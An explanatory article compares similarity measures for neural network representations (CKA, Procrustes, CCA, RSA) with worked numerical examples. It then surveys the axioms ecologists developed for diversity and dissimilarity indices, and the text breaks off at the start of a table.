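# What a measure of similarity between neural network representations should satisfy: requirements from ecology, applied to CKA, Procrustes and related measures

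## What does it mean to compare two representations?

A representational similarity measure is a formula that takes the internal activity of two neural networks, or of two layers or versions of one network, and returns a single number for how alike they are. Neuroscientists introduced several of these measures to compare brain recordings, and machine-learning researchers adopted them largely unchanged. These researchers use them to study whether separately trained networks organise images or sentences in the same way, and how much a layer changes with further training. People who work on AI safety are also interested in such changes, because they want to detect when an update has altered a model internally even though its answers look the same.

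Many formulas measure the similarity between two neural network representations, and they do not always agree. Ecologists, who compare sites by the species living there, also accumulated many indices and responded by writing down the properties an index must have. Whether the same approach would help with neural networks depends first on what the formulas compare.

### Activations, centring and the kernel matrix

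A neural network processes an input through a series of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers produced by the previous layer and computes a new list, called its activations, with one number for each of its units (or "neurons"). If we feed n inputs to the network and record the activations of a layer with d units, using one row per input, we get a matrix X with n rows and d columns. This matrix is the layer's representation. In most machine-learning work, each row corresponds to a single image or sentence. In neuroscience, a row is often an average over repeated trials or over every input in a category (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026, *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*).

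Now run a second network on the same n inputs and collect its matrix Y. Row 5 of X and row 5 of Y come from the same input. Column 5 of X and column 5 of Y have, in general, nothing to do with each other: the order of units in a layer is arbitrary, and the two layers may not even have the same number of them. This rules out the obvious approach of subtracting one matrix from the other. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, make the point with a network whose units someone has merely shuffled. Intuitively nothing has changed, yet the difference between the two matrices is almost never zero. (A model compared with an earlier copy of itself is an exception, since column 5 then comes from the same unit both times.)

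The usual solution starts by centring each matrix, which means subtracting each column's mean so that zero stands for the layer's average response. The centred matrix X then gives the kernel matrix K = XXᵀ, whose n rows and n columns correspond to inputs rather than units. The entry for inputs i and j is the inner product of their activations, found by multiplying the two lists feature by feature and adding up the results. It is large and positive when both inputs push the layer away from its average in the same direction, and negative when they push it in opposite directions. The other layer's kernel matrix, L = YYᵀ, has the same shape as K however wide the layers are, and each entry refers to the same pair of inputs in both.

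### Transformations and invariance

Shuffling the units is only one of the changes that a researcher might want a measure to disregard. Five matter for what follows.

| Transformation | New matrix | Distances between inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | XP: the same columns in another order | stay the same |
| Rotation (including reflections) | XQ, with QᵀQ = I | stay the same |
| Uniform scaling | aX, with a > 0 | all grow or shrink by the factor a |
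| Translation | X + 1bᵀ: the same vector b added to every row | stay the same |
| Invertible linear map | XA, with A any invertible matrix | generally change, and not all by the same factor |

A permutation is a special kind of rotation, and rotations and uniform scalings are both special kinds of invertible linear map. A general invertible linear map can also stretch some directions more than others.

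A measure is invariant to a transformation if applying the transformation to either representation does not change the score. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of the field, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out that such a measure cannot distinguish two representations that differ only by that transformation. Choosing a measure's invariances therefore means choosing which differences it cannot detect. Researchers disagree about which invariances a measure should have, above all about invariance to invertible linear maps.

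Rotating X by an orthogonal matrix Q leaves the kernel matrix unchanged, because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Any score computed from kernel matrices alone is therefore invariant to rotation, and hence to permutation. Centring removes translations, and dividing by the norm of the matrix removes uniform scaling.

### Six measures

In the formulas below, X and Y are centred, and ‖M‖ is the size of a matrix M, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

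Linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, treats the two kernel matrices as long lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ⟨K, L⟩ means multiplying matching entries and summing. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the two networks agree on which pairs of inputs are similar. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced it to the study of neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They also point out that the linear version equals the RV coefficient, an older statistic for comparing tables of data, and derive the second form of the formula, which gives the same score from inner products between features instead of between inputs.

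Procrustes distance works on the activations directly. Scale both matrices to size 1, rotate one onto the other as well as possible, and measure what is left over:

d(X, Y) = min over rotations Q of ‖X − YQ‖ = √(2 − 2‖XᵀY‖∗)

The starred norm is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The formula gives a distance, so 0 means the two clouds of points have the same shape. The largest possible value is √2. The formula requires layers of equal width when it is written as a rotation. If the widths differ, researchers pad the narrower matrix with columns of zeros or project both matrices onto the same number of dimensions.

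Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's features and a weighted sum of Y's features that correlate as strongly as possible. That correlation is ρ₁. It then looks for another such pair, uncorrelated with the one before, and continues until the narrower representation, with p features, runs out. A common summary is the average:

CCA(X, Y) = (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ) / p

It measures how much the subspaces spanned by the two networks' features overlap, regardless of how much variance lies along each direction.

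Linear regression asks how well one representation can be reconstructed from the other. With X as the target and Y as the predictor,

R² = 1 − min over B of ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

which is the share of X's variance that a linear readout of Y recovers. Swap the roles and the answer usually changes. If Y lacks something that X contains, no linear map will restore it and the score falls, while X may still reproduce everything in Y. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the neuroscientist Alex Williams reads the difference this way: a high regression score means that one system carries the information needed to reconstruct the other, and a high geometric score means that both organise it alike.

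Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, is better thought of as a recipe. For each network, fill an n-by-n table with the distances between its responses to every pair of inputs, then correlate the two tables:

RSA(X, Y) = corr(distances in X, distances in Y)

A high value means that pairs of inputs lying far apart in one network tend to lie far apart in the other. The method leaves open which distance and which correlation to use, and these choices affect the measure's properties as well as its numerical values. The original version, from neuroscience, defines the distance between two inputs as one minus the Pearson correlation between their activations. This version is not invariant to rotation, because Pearson correlation subtracts each input's mean over the features, and a rotation can change that mean. The version with Euclidean distance is invariant to rotation.

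Neighbour overlap discards everything except who is close to whom. For each input i, let N(i) be its k nearest neighbours in X and M(i) its k nearest neighbours in Y. The score is the average share they have in common:

overlap(X, Y) = average over i of |N(i) ∩ M(i)| / k

Klabunde and colleagues give a variant that divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct inputs in the two sets combined, instead of by k. If each set has ten neighbours and five are in both, the plain share is 5/10, or 0.5, and the variant gives 5/15, or 0.33.

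Linear CKA and Procrustes distance are invariant to permutation, rotation, uniform scaling and translation, and so are RSA and neighbour overlap when they use Euclidean distance. None of these four measures is invariant to all invertible linear maps, but CCA is, and regression is invariant to them only on the predictor's side.

### When RSA and CKA are the same thing

RSA and CKA grew up in different research communities, and people mostly treat them as separate tools. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, shows that a single step separates their most common forms. The squared Euclidean distance between inputs i and j is

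Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

Centring the distance table makes every row and column sum to zero. This removes Kᵢᵢ, which is constant along row i, and Kⱼⱼ, which is constant down column j, leaving −2 times the centred kernel matrix. The tables for both representations have the factor −2, so it cancels in their cosine similarity. RSA with squared Euclidean distances, centred tables and cosine similarity is therefore exactly linear CKA.

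Without centring, two distance tables tend to look somewhat alike whatever they contain, because distances are never negative. If one network places three inputs at 1, −1 and 0 on a line and another places them at 1, 1 and −2, linear CKA is 0 but the uncentred cosine is 1/3. Williams reports that no arrangement of three points in the plane brings the uncentred score below 1/3, though he leaves open whether centring is always desirable. The equivalence does not extend to RSA with Spearman's rank correlation, a popular choice that is hard to analyse mathematically.

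### Four inputs worked through

Suppose three networks see the same four inputs. X and Y have two units each, and Z has one.

| Input | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| b | (2, −1) | (1, −1) | 2 |
| c | (−2, 1) | (−1, 1) | −2 |
| d | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) | −2 |

Every column already has mean zero. The inputs form a rectangle in X and a square in Y. In Z they lie on a line, with a and b at one point and c and d at another. Which of Y and Z is more similar to X?

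CKA compares X and Y through their kernel matrices, K and L. The row for input a is (5, 3, −3, −5) in K and (2, 0, 0, −2) in L, and the other rows hold the same numbers in a different order. Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 20 for each row, or 80 in total. The squared entries sum to 272 for K and 32 for L, so CKA = 80 / √(272 × 32) = 0.857.

For Procrustes, XᵀY is diagonal, with entries 8 and 4. The rectangle and the square are already lined up, so no rotation improves the fit, and the nuclear norm is 8 + 4 = 12. Scaling both matrices to size 1 divides this by √20 × √8, giving 0.949 and a distance of √(2 − 2 × 0.949) = 0.320. The same steps work for Z, and the other measures follow from their formulas. The RSA rows use squared Euclidean distances.

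| Measure | X and Y | X and Z |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA (1 = alike) | 0.857 | 0.970 |
| Procrustes distance (0 = alike) | 0.320 | 0.460 |
| CCA, average correlation | 1 | 1 |
| RSA, Pearson correlation | 0.693 | 0.971 |
| RSA, Spearman correlation | 0.866 | 0.866 |
| Regression, X as target | 1 | 0.8 |
| Regression, X as predictor | 1 | 1 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 2 | 1 | undefined (ties) |

The line is closer to the rectangle than the square is under CKA, but the square is closer under Procrustes distance. The two are equally close under CCA, and RSA gives either the same ordering as CKA or a tie, depending on the correlation used.

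CKA and Procrustes disagree because they weight directions differently. CKA is built from products of products, so it weights each direction by the square of its variance. X has four times as much variance along its long side as along its short side, so the long side supplies 256 of the 272 in the squared size of K, and flattening the short side to nothing lowers CKA only slightly. Procrustes distance gives the short side more weight. Both measures have the same invariances on the list above, so a measure's invariances are not enough to predict how it will rank two candidates.

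### Dozens of measures, different rankings

The example above has only four inputs, and the measures can disagree less on real networks. Khaous and Wisniewski scored 27 representations of speech, in fifteen languages, by how well each recovers the known acoustic arrangement of vowels. The rankings from RSA, CKA and Procrustes correlated at 0.94 to 0.97. But much of that agreement came from cases that are easy to rank without these measures, since the 27 included untrained networks and a model trained only on images. Among the 16 representations left after removing these controls, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91, and on English alone RSA and Procrustes correlated at only 0.635.

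The measures also don't share a scale. In the same study, the untrained networks scored about 0.50 by RSA, 0.67 by CKA and 0.83 by a similarity form of Procrustes. A score of 0.8 would therefore be higher than the untrained networks' score under RSA or CKA, but lower under Procrustes.

The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people watching short videos. When similarity was measured by regression, the best models matched or exceeded the agreement between one person's brain and another's in almost every region, which would suggest that the benchmark is saturated and can't measure further improvement. RSA showed no such saturation on the same data.

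Klabunde and colleagues list 36 measures in their survey. Measures with the same name may also be calculated differently. In *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) found naming and implementation so varied that they began a code library to standardise them. Williams and colleagues complained in 2021 that it is unclear how to choose a measure without a unifying theory, and they required that a measure be a distance in the strict mathematical sense. Williams's more recent advice in The Transmitter is to report several measures side by side, which is sensible but leaves the user stuck when the scores conflict. Suppose X is a model before an update and Z is the same model afterwards. The update has merged inputs a and b completely, so nothing downstream of this layer can tell them apart, yet the linear CKA between X and Z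 is 0.97. Someone has to decide beforehand whether a change of that kind may count as small.

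## How did ecologists decide what a diversity index must satisfy?

Ecologists had to settle a similar question about a simpler quantity, the diversity of a single community. A community here means the organisms living together at one site, and the data are a list of proportions p₁, …, p_S, one for each of its S species, which add up to 1. Three ways of turning this list into a single number became standard:

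- Richness is the number of species, S.
- Shannon's index is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Claude Shannon devised it in 1948 to measure the information in messages. In ecology it measures how uncertain we are about the species of an organism picked at random.
- Simpson's index, from 1949, is Σ pᵢ², the probability that two organisms picked at random belong to the same species. It falls as diversity rises, so ecologists often subtract it from 1 and call the result the Gini-Simpson index.

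Suppose community A has 11 species. One makes up half of the organisms, and each of the other ten makes up 5%. Community B has five equally common species. A is more diverse by richness (11 against 5) and by Shannon's index (1.84 against 1.61), but B is more diverse by the Gini-Simpson index (0.80 against 0.725).

By the late 1960s ecologists had many more indices than these. In 1971 the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert complained that "species diversity" now meant no more than "something to do with community structure", and called it a nonconcept (Justus 2010, *A Case Study in Concept Determination*). He wanted ecologists to stop relying on "a plethora of indices" (quoted in Ricotta, Kosman and colleagues, *On two dissimilarity-based measures of functional beta diversity*) and to measure properties with a clear biological meaning instead. One candidate was the probability that two organisms that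 meet belong to different species. Its formula is the Gini-Simpson index with a small correction for the size of the community. The formula gives the right probability only if species meet in proportion to their abundance, which they don't in patchy habitats.

### The first axioms

Other researchers kept the concept of diversity and wrote down what an index of it must satisfy. Grabchak, Marcon and colleagues (2017), in *The generalized Simpson's entropy is a measure of biodiversity*, set out four of the usual axioms:

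- Symmetry: listing the species in another order does not change the index.
- Continuity: a small change in the proportions changes the index only a little.
- Maximum at evenness: for a fixed number of species, the index is highest when all are equally common.
- Transfer of abundance: replacing some organisms of a common species with organisms of a rarer one raises the index, provided that the rarer species does not overtake the common one.

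Symmetry and continuity came from information theory. The transfer axiom came from research on income inequality, where a transfer moves money from a richer person to a poorer one. This axiom implies that the index is highest when all species are equally abundant, because in any less even community a transfer could still raise it.

If three species have proportions 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, transferring 0.1 from the first to the last raises Shannon's index from 0.80 to 0.95 and the Gini-Simpson index from 0.46 to 0.56. Richness stays at 3, so it fails the axiom that such a transfer must increase diversity. Richness also rises by 1 when a new species appears, even if that species makes up only one organism in a thousand.

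Some ecologists keep an index even if it fails an axiom. Grabchak and colleagues defend a family of indices, Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^r, most of which violate the transfer axiom when the two species involved are both very abundant. But ecologists can estimate these indices without bias from small samples, which is not possible for most popular indices. The review *Ecological Diversity* (2018) also treats a failed axiom as a warning sign whose importance depends on how the index is used. For example, an index that fails the transfer axiom is unsuitable for ranking communities.

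Shannon's index and the Gini-Simpson index satisfy all four axioms, yet they rank A and B in opposite orders. The axioms rule out some bad indices, but they don't determine which of the remaining ones to use or what their values mean.

### The replication principle

If a community of 16 equally common species is reduced to eight equally common species, most people would say that its diversity has halved. But the Gini-Simpson index falls by less than 7%, from 1 − 1/16 = 0.9375 to 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, and Shannon's index falls by a quarter, from 2.77 to 2.08. The distortion is worse in richer communities. *Ecological Diversity* describes a disaster that reduces a million equally common species to 100. The Gini-Simpson index falls from 0.999999 to 0.99, or about 1%, so an ecologist who reported the percentage change would conclude that little had happened.

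The replication principle rules this out. If we pool m equally large, equally diverse communities that share no species, the diversity of the whole must be m times the diversity of each. For example, pooling two such communities of eight equally common species gives one of 16 equally common species, so the diversity must double.

We can fix both indices by converting each to an effective number of species, the number of equally common species that would give the observed value of the index. With D equally common species, the Gini-Simpson index is 1 − 1/D and Shannon's index is ln D. Solving for D gives effective numbers of 1/Σ pᵢ² for Gini-Simpson and e^H for Shannon. For the community above, both fall from 16 to 8 after the loss.

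Converting an index to an effective number never changes which of two communities has the higher value, so the original index is good enough for ranking. The effective number is needed for statements about proportions, such as half the diversity or a 10% loss. *The definition and measurement of heterogeneity* (Nunes, Trappenberg and Alda, 2020) explains why with an analogy from the ecologist Lou Jost. A sphere's radius rises and falls with its volume, but it isn't a measure of volume, because merging two equal spheres doubles the volume without doubling the radius.

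### Hill numbers and the order q

The two effective numbers belong to one family, named after the ecologist M. O. Hill, who published it in 1973. To derive it, pick an organism at random and note how abundant its species is. The value is pᵢ with probability pᵢ. If the typical value is high, a few species dominate and diversity is low, so a natural measure of diversity is 1 divided by the average of these abundances. There are many kinds of average. A power mean raises each value to some power, averages the results and then undoes the power. With the power q − 1, the average abundance is (Σ pᵢ · pᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(q−1)), and its reciprocal is the Hill number of order q:

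D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The sum runs over the species that are present. For S equally common species it equals S · S^(−q) = S^(1−q), so D_q = S, as an effective number should. D_q also satisfies replication. Pooling m equal communities with no shared species divides every proportion by m and gives m times as many terms, which multiplies the sum by m^(1−q) and D_q by m.

At q = 0, every term in the sum is 1, so D_q is richness. At q = 2, it is 1/Σ pᵢ². The formula is undefined at q = 1, but D_q converges to e^H as q approaches 1. As q grows without limit, D_q converges to 1 divided by the largest proportion. At q = 0, a species with a single organism counts as much as the most common one, and rare species count for less as the order q increases.

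| Order q | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (richness) | 11 | 5 |
| 1 (from Shannon) | 6.3 | 5 |
| 2 (from Simpson) | 3.6 | 5 |
| ∞ (commonest species only) | 2 | 5 |

Community A is more diverse at low orders because of its ten rare species, but above about q = 1.4 the other community is more diverse. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, plot D_q against q and call the curve a diversity profile. In their view, the disagreement between indices that troubled Hurlbert means only that profiles can cross. Crossings are common. Among 16 seabed sites off Norway, at least 53 of the 120 pairs have profiles that cross. Where profiles cross is also informative. On a Caribbean reef, surveys found three fewer coral species in 2005 than in 1996, but the profiles cross at about q = 0.3, and above that the 2005 community is more diverse because its corals are more evenly distributed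 among species.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2024) cites a proof by the mathematician Tom Leinster that, if all species are completely distinct, the Hill numbers are the only measures that satisfy a short list of axioms, including being an effective number. Under these axioms, ecologists only have to choose a value of q instead of choosing among dozens of formulas.

### Adding similarity between species

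Hill numbers still give six species of barnacle the same diversity as six wildly different animals in the same proportions. Leinster and Cobbold correct this with a table Z, whose entry Zᵢⱼ is the similarity between species i and j, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. The quantity

(Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

is the expected similarity between a member of species i and an organism picked at random. It is high if species i is common or resembles common species, and they call it the species' ordinariness. Putting ordinariness in the place of abundance in the average above gives

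D_q = (Σ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

When different species have zero similarity, (Zp)ᵢ is pᵢ and the formula gives the Hill number. At q = 2, the formula is 1/Σ pᵢZᵢⱼpⱼ, or 1 divided by the average similarity of two organisms picked at random.

One of their examples uses counts of six butterfly species from the canopy and understorey of a rainforest in Ecuador. If all species are treated as completely distinct, the order-2 diversity is 3.7 for the canopy and 3.2 for the understorey. If two species of the same genus are instead given a similarity of 0.5, the values are 2.4 and 2.8. The ranking reverses because 72% of the canopy butterflies belong to a single genus.

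Leinster and Cobbold argue that any diversity measure that includes similarity should meet nine conditions, and prove that theirs meets them at every order.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Effective number | S equally common, wholly dissimilar species have diversity S |
| Modularity | If a community splits into groups with no species in common and no similarity between them, the sizes and diversities of the groups determine the diversity of the whole |
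| Replication | If m such groups have equal sizes and the same diversity d, the whole has diversity md |
| Symmetry | The order in which the species are listed makes no difference |
| Absent species | Adding a species of zero abundance to the list makes no difference |
| Identical species | Merging two identical species into one makes no difference |
| Monotonicity | Raising similarities between species never raises diversity |
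| Naive model | Ignoring similarities never lowers diversity |
| Range | Diversity lies between 1 and S |

The identical-species condition matters most in practice, because biologists revise their classifications and an index should not change sharply when they do. Suppose that three completely distinct species have proportions 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and that a taxonomist splits the last into two species of 0.3 each. If the index ignores similarity, diversity of order infinity doubles from 1.67 to 3.33. If the two new species have a similarity of 0.9, it rises only to 1.75, and if they are identical, it stays at 1.67. Identical species have the same ordinariness, so their two terms in the formula add up to the single term of the merged species.

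*Decomposing diversity into measures of evenness, similarity, and richness* (Chen and Grinfeld, 2024) restates the condition in terms of adding a species identical to one already present. This is accurate if the new species takes over part of the existing species' abundance. If it brings extra organisms, the proportions change, and diversity can change too.

The older axiom of "maximum at evenness" does not hold once a diversity index takes the similarity between species into account. Chen and Grinfeld consider three species, two of which have a similarity of 0.7 to each other and 0.4 to the third. Diversity is highest when the third species makes up about 43% of the community and the other two about 29% each, rather than when all three are equally common. This axiom and the transfer axiom both assume that species are equally different from one another.

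Another objection is that someone has to choose the values in the table Z, and the 0.5 for butterflies of the same genus was arbitrary. Leinster and Cobbold reply that ignoring similarity is also a choice, and an extreme one, because it sets the similarity between any two different species to zero. They accept that the result depends on which characteristics matter to the user, so one community can be more diverse than another genetically but less diverse functionally.

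### Two objections to the lists

Different lists of requirements can favour different indices. Justus defends seven criteria for indices that ignore similarity between species. Simpson's index (in its Gini-Simpson form) meets six of them and Shannon's meets five. Of the two, only Simpson's meets the criterion that, for a given number of species, evenness must depend only on the straight-line distance between the list of proportions and the perfectly even list. Justus starts from a community with proportions 12/32, 8/32, 8/32 and 4/32. Making the rarest species rarer can give 13/32, 9/32, 9/32 and 1/32, and making the most common one more common can give 15/32, 7/32, 7/32 and 3/32. Both new lists are equally far from perfect evenness. The Gini-Simpson index is 0.676 for both, but Shannon's index is 1.19 for the first and 1.24 for the second, because it gives more weight to rare species. Both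 indices fail the remaining criterion, that evenness must decrease linearly with distance from the perfectly even list.

This is weaker support for Simpson's index than it looks. The squared distance from perfect evenness equals Σ pᵢ² − 1/S, so the criterion that Shannon's index fails nearly restates Simpson's formula. Justus concedes that other distances are defensible and that nobody knows whether the result would hold under them. Justus also proposes two indices, built directly on the distance, that might meet all seven criteria. But the distance is zero for every perfectly even community, so neither index can distinguish ten equally common species from a thousand, and one of the criteria requires the richer community to score as more diverse.

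The ecologist E. C. Pielou had earlier used an axiom to reach the opposite verdict. Pielou required that when organisms are classified in two independent ways, say by species and by habitat, the diversity of the combined classification be the sum of the two diversities. Only Shannon's index satisfies both this requirement and some milder conditions. Justus rejects the requirement because Pielou gave no reason why diversity should add up. Any axiom needs a justification that does not already assume the favoured formula. Replication has such a justification in the ordinary meaning of "twice as diverse". It is also compatible with most of what Justus wants, since 1/Σ pᵢ² satisfies replication and meets the same six criteria as Simpson's index.

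Kvålseth (2015), in *Evenness indices once again*, argues against requiring the replication principle of evenness indices, which measure only how equal the proportions are, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. For these indices, the principle requires the value to stay the same when every species is duplicated. Duplicating the community (0.80, 0.20) gives (0.40, 0.40, 0.10, 0.10), and Kvålseth finds it hard to accept that the two are equally even, since the proportions in the second differ by less. One could reply that the common species are four times as abundant as the rare ones in both. Either way, the objection doesn't apply to diversity indices. The order-2 Hill number doubles from 1.47 to 2.94, as it should. Dividing it by the number of species gives an evenness of 0.74 for both communities, and the objection applies only to this evenness.

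### From species to eigenvalues

Machine-learning researchers often want to know how varied a set of images or sentences is, but such sets don't come sorted into species. Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, get round this with a kernel matrix. The user chooses a similarity function that gives each item a similarity of 1 to itself, and fills an n-by-n matrix K with the similarities between all pairs of items. The function must be one for which K has no negative eigenvalues. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of K/n then add up to 1, just as proportions do, and the Vendi score applies Shannon's formula to them:

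VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Eigenvalues can replace proportions because, as Pasarkar and Dieng prove, the nonzero eigenvalues equal the proportions whenever the items fall into wholly distinct types. For example, if three of four images are identical and the fourth is completely unlike them, K/4 has two nonzero eigenvalues, 3/4 and 1/4, which are the proportions of the two kinds of image. Pasarkar and Dieng also extend the score to every order q by putting the eigenvalues into Hill's formula. When items are partly similar, the eigenvalues no longer correspond to types, but the score is still an effective number of distinct items.

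Friedman and Dieng prove four properties of their score: it is an effective number, merging identical items doesn't change it, reordering the items doesn't change it, and the score of a set made up of wholly dissimilar groups can be computed from the groups' sizes and scores. The last property implies replication. Monotonicity is not among the four, and the order-1 score violates it. Suppose the second of three items has a similarity of 1/√2 to each of the others. Raising the similarity between the first and third from 0 to 0.1 raises the order-1 score from 1.89 to 1.99. The same change lowers the order-2 score from 1.80 to 1.79, and the order-2 score always satisfies monotonicity when similarities are non-negative.

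Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers had been using the order-2 formula under another name. The participation ratio of a representation is

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of its centred kernel matrix. Dividing them by their sum turns this into 1/Σ λᵢ², the Hill number of order 2. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe it as a popular measure of dimensionality, although the usual estimate is biased when the sample is small. Each nonzero eigenvalue is proportional to the variance along one of the perpendicular directions in which the activations spread, so the ratio is an effective number of directions. If D directions carry equal variance and the rest none, it equals D. A further direction with a tiny variance barely changes it, whereas the ordinary count of dimensions goes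 up by one.

In the four-input example, the rectangle X has 80% of its variance along the long side and 20% along the short side, so its participation ratio is 1/(0.64 + 0.04) = 1.47. The ratio is 2 for the square Y and 1 for the line Z. The rectangle has 1.65 effective dimensions at order 1 and 2 at order 0, so q again determines how much the weaker directions count.

The ratio is also a case of Leinster and Cobbold's formula. In terms of the kernel matrix, it is (Σ Kᵢᵢ)² / Σ Kᵢⱼ², which is their order-2 diversity if we treat each input as a species. An input's abundance is its share Kᵢᵢ/Σ Kᵢᵢ of the total squared activation, and the similarity of two inputs is the squared cosine of the angle between their activations. All nine conditions therefore hold for a given kernel matrix. However, squaring the cosine has the odd effect of making inputs with exactly opposite activations count as identical.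 In the rectangle, a and d are opposite corners, as are b and c, so the four inputs amount to two species with a similarity of 0.36, and their diversity is again 1.47.

A participation ratio describes one representation, as a diversity index describes one community. Two networks can both have a ratio of 1.47 and still group inputs differently, just as two forests can be equally diverse without sharing any species.

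## What must an index of difference between two communities satisfy?

A dissimilarity index takes the abundance of every species at two sites and returns one number for how much the sites differ. Ecologists use these indices to study beta diversity, the variation in species composition from site to site within a region. They use a different kind of index to determine whether two sites share any species.

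The Euclidean distance between two sites is the square root of the sum of squared differences in their species' abundances. *Types of distance coefficients*, a teaching text from the Quebec Centre for Biodiversity Science (QCBS), illustrates a problem with this measure using three sites. Site 1 has abundances (0, 4, 8), site 2 has (0, 1, 1) and site 3 has (1, 0, 0).

| Index | Sites 1 and 2 | Sites 1 and 3 | Sites 2 and 3 |
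|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 7.62 | 9.00 | 1.73 |
| Chord distance | 0.32 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.17 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Bray-Curtis dissimilarity | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |

Sites 2 and 3 are the closest pair by Euclidean distance, although they have no species in common. Sites 1 and 2 have the same two species but are more than four times as far apart. Ecologists call this the Orlóci paradox. Sites 2 and 3 are close because both have very few organisms, so the differences between their species counts are small. QCBS attributes the paradox to "double zeros", species that are missing from both sites, but sites 2 and 3 have none.

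Orlóci's remedy was the chord distance, which divides each site's abundances by the square root of their summed squares and then takes the Euclidean distance. Two sites with the same proportions are at distance 0, and two sites with no species in common are always √2 apart. The Hellinger distance is the Euclidean distance between the square roots of the proportions, which gives rare species more weight. Bray-Curtis divides the sum of the absolute differences in abundance by the total number of organisms at both sites. It also puts sites 1 and 2 closest, but at 0.71, because it counts the difference in total abundance (12 organisms against 2), which the chord distance ignores.

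### Fourteen properties

Legendre and De Cáceres (2013) checked 16 indices against 14 properties in *Beta diversity as the variance of community data*. They consider the first nine necessary in any study of beta diversity and let the user decide whether the other five are needed.

| | Property | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Minimum of zero | The index is never negative, and is zero for a site compared with itself |
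| P2 | Symmetry | The order of the two sites makes no difference |
| P3 | Monotonicity | Increasing the difference in a species' abundance between the sites raises the index |
| P4 | Double-zero asymmetry | Adding a species absent from both sites changes nothing, but adding one equally abundant at both lowers the index |
| P5 | Largest value for no overlap | No pair of sites scores higher than a pair with no species in common |
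| P6 | Nestedness | Adding species that only one of the sites has never lowers the index |
| P7 | Species replication | Duplicating every species in the table changes nothing |
| P8 | Measurement units | Multiplying all abundances at both sites by the same number changes nothing |
| P9 | Upper bound | The index has a fixed maximum |
| P10 | Number of species | With presence-absence data, only the share of each site's species that also occur at the other site matters |
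| P11 | Total abundance | Multiplying all abundances at one site by a constant changes nothing |
| P12 | Undersampling | The index includes a correction for species that the sample missed |
| P13 | Euclidean property | The sites can be drawn as points whose straight-line distances equal the index, or its square root |
| P14 | Transformation | Transforming the abundances and then taking the Euclidean distance gives the index |

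P4 comes from the theory of ecological niches. Suppose a species that needs a moderate pH is missing from two lakes. Both may be too acidic for it, or one may be too acidic and the other too alkaline, so we can't infer from its absence whether the lakes are alike. If it lives in both, we can infer that they are alike in having a pH it tolerates. Euclidean distance treats shared absence and equal abundance identically, since 0 − 0 and 5 − 5 both add nothing to the sum.

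P5 rules out the Orlóci paradox. One of Legendre and De Cáceres's test tables shows that converting abundances to proportions does not prevent this paradox. Two sites have the same two species, in proportions 0.3 and 0.7 at one site and 0.7 and 0.3 at the other. Another two sites have ten equally abundant species each and share none. The Euclidean distance between the proportions (the species profile distance) is 0.57 for the first pair and 0.45 for the second. This index also breaks P6. Two sites with k equally abundant species each and no overlap are √(2/k) apart, so the distance between them shrinks as the number of unique species grows.

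Ecologists need P7 to P9 to compare one region with another. P7 resembles the replication principle for diversity, but it requires the index to stay the same rather than multiply. P8 requires that the values not depend on whether biomass is in grams or milligrams. P9 lets ecologists express a region's beta diversity as a share of its maximum possible value.

P10 and P11 help when sampling plots differ in size or in the effort spent on them, because both affect how many species and organisms turn up. For P10, let a be the number of species that two sites share, and b and c the numbers found only at the first and only at the second. The shared species make up p₁ = a/(a + b) of the first site's list and p₂ = a/(a + c) of the second's. Jaccard's similarity, an index from the early twentieth century, is

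a/(a + b + c) = 1/(1/p₁ + 1/p₂ − 1)

The score doesn't depend on the number of species, so two sites that share half of their species score 1/3 whether they have four species each or four hundred. Where sampling has been uniform, however, an ecologist may want a difference in richness or total abundance to count, so Legendre and De Cáceres don't require these two properties.

P13 and P14 matter for ordination, which draws maps that place similar sites close together. Some popular indices need adjustment before they can be used this way. Sørensen's index, the presence-absence form of Bray-Curtis, is (b + c)/(2a + b + c). UW Pressbooks' *Common Distance Measures*, a chapter of an online university textbook, compares three plots: one with species A, B and C, one with D and E, and one with all five. The first two plots are 1 apart, but the third is 0.25 from the first and 0.43 from the second,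 so the route through the third plot is shorter than the direct one. Taking square roots solves this problem, as 0.5 and 0.65 add up to more than 1. None of the nine required properties rules out an index that has this problem.

### Which coefficients pass

All 16 coefficients satisfy P1 to P3 according to Legendre and De Cáceres. The remaining properties divide them into five types.

| Coefficient | Type | Required properties it lacks | Use-dependent properties it has |
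|---|---|---|---|
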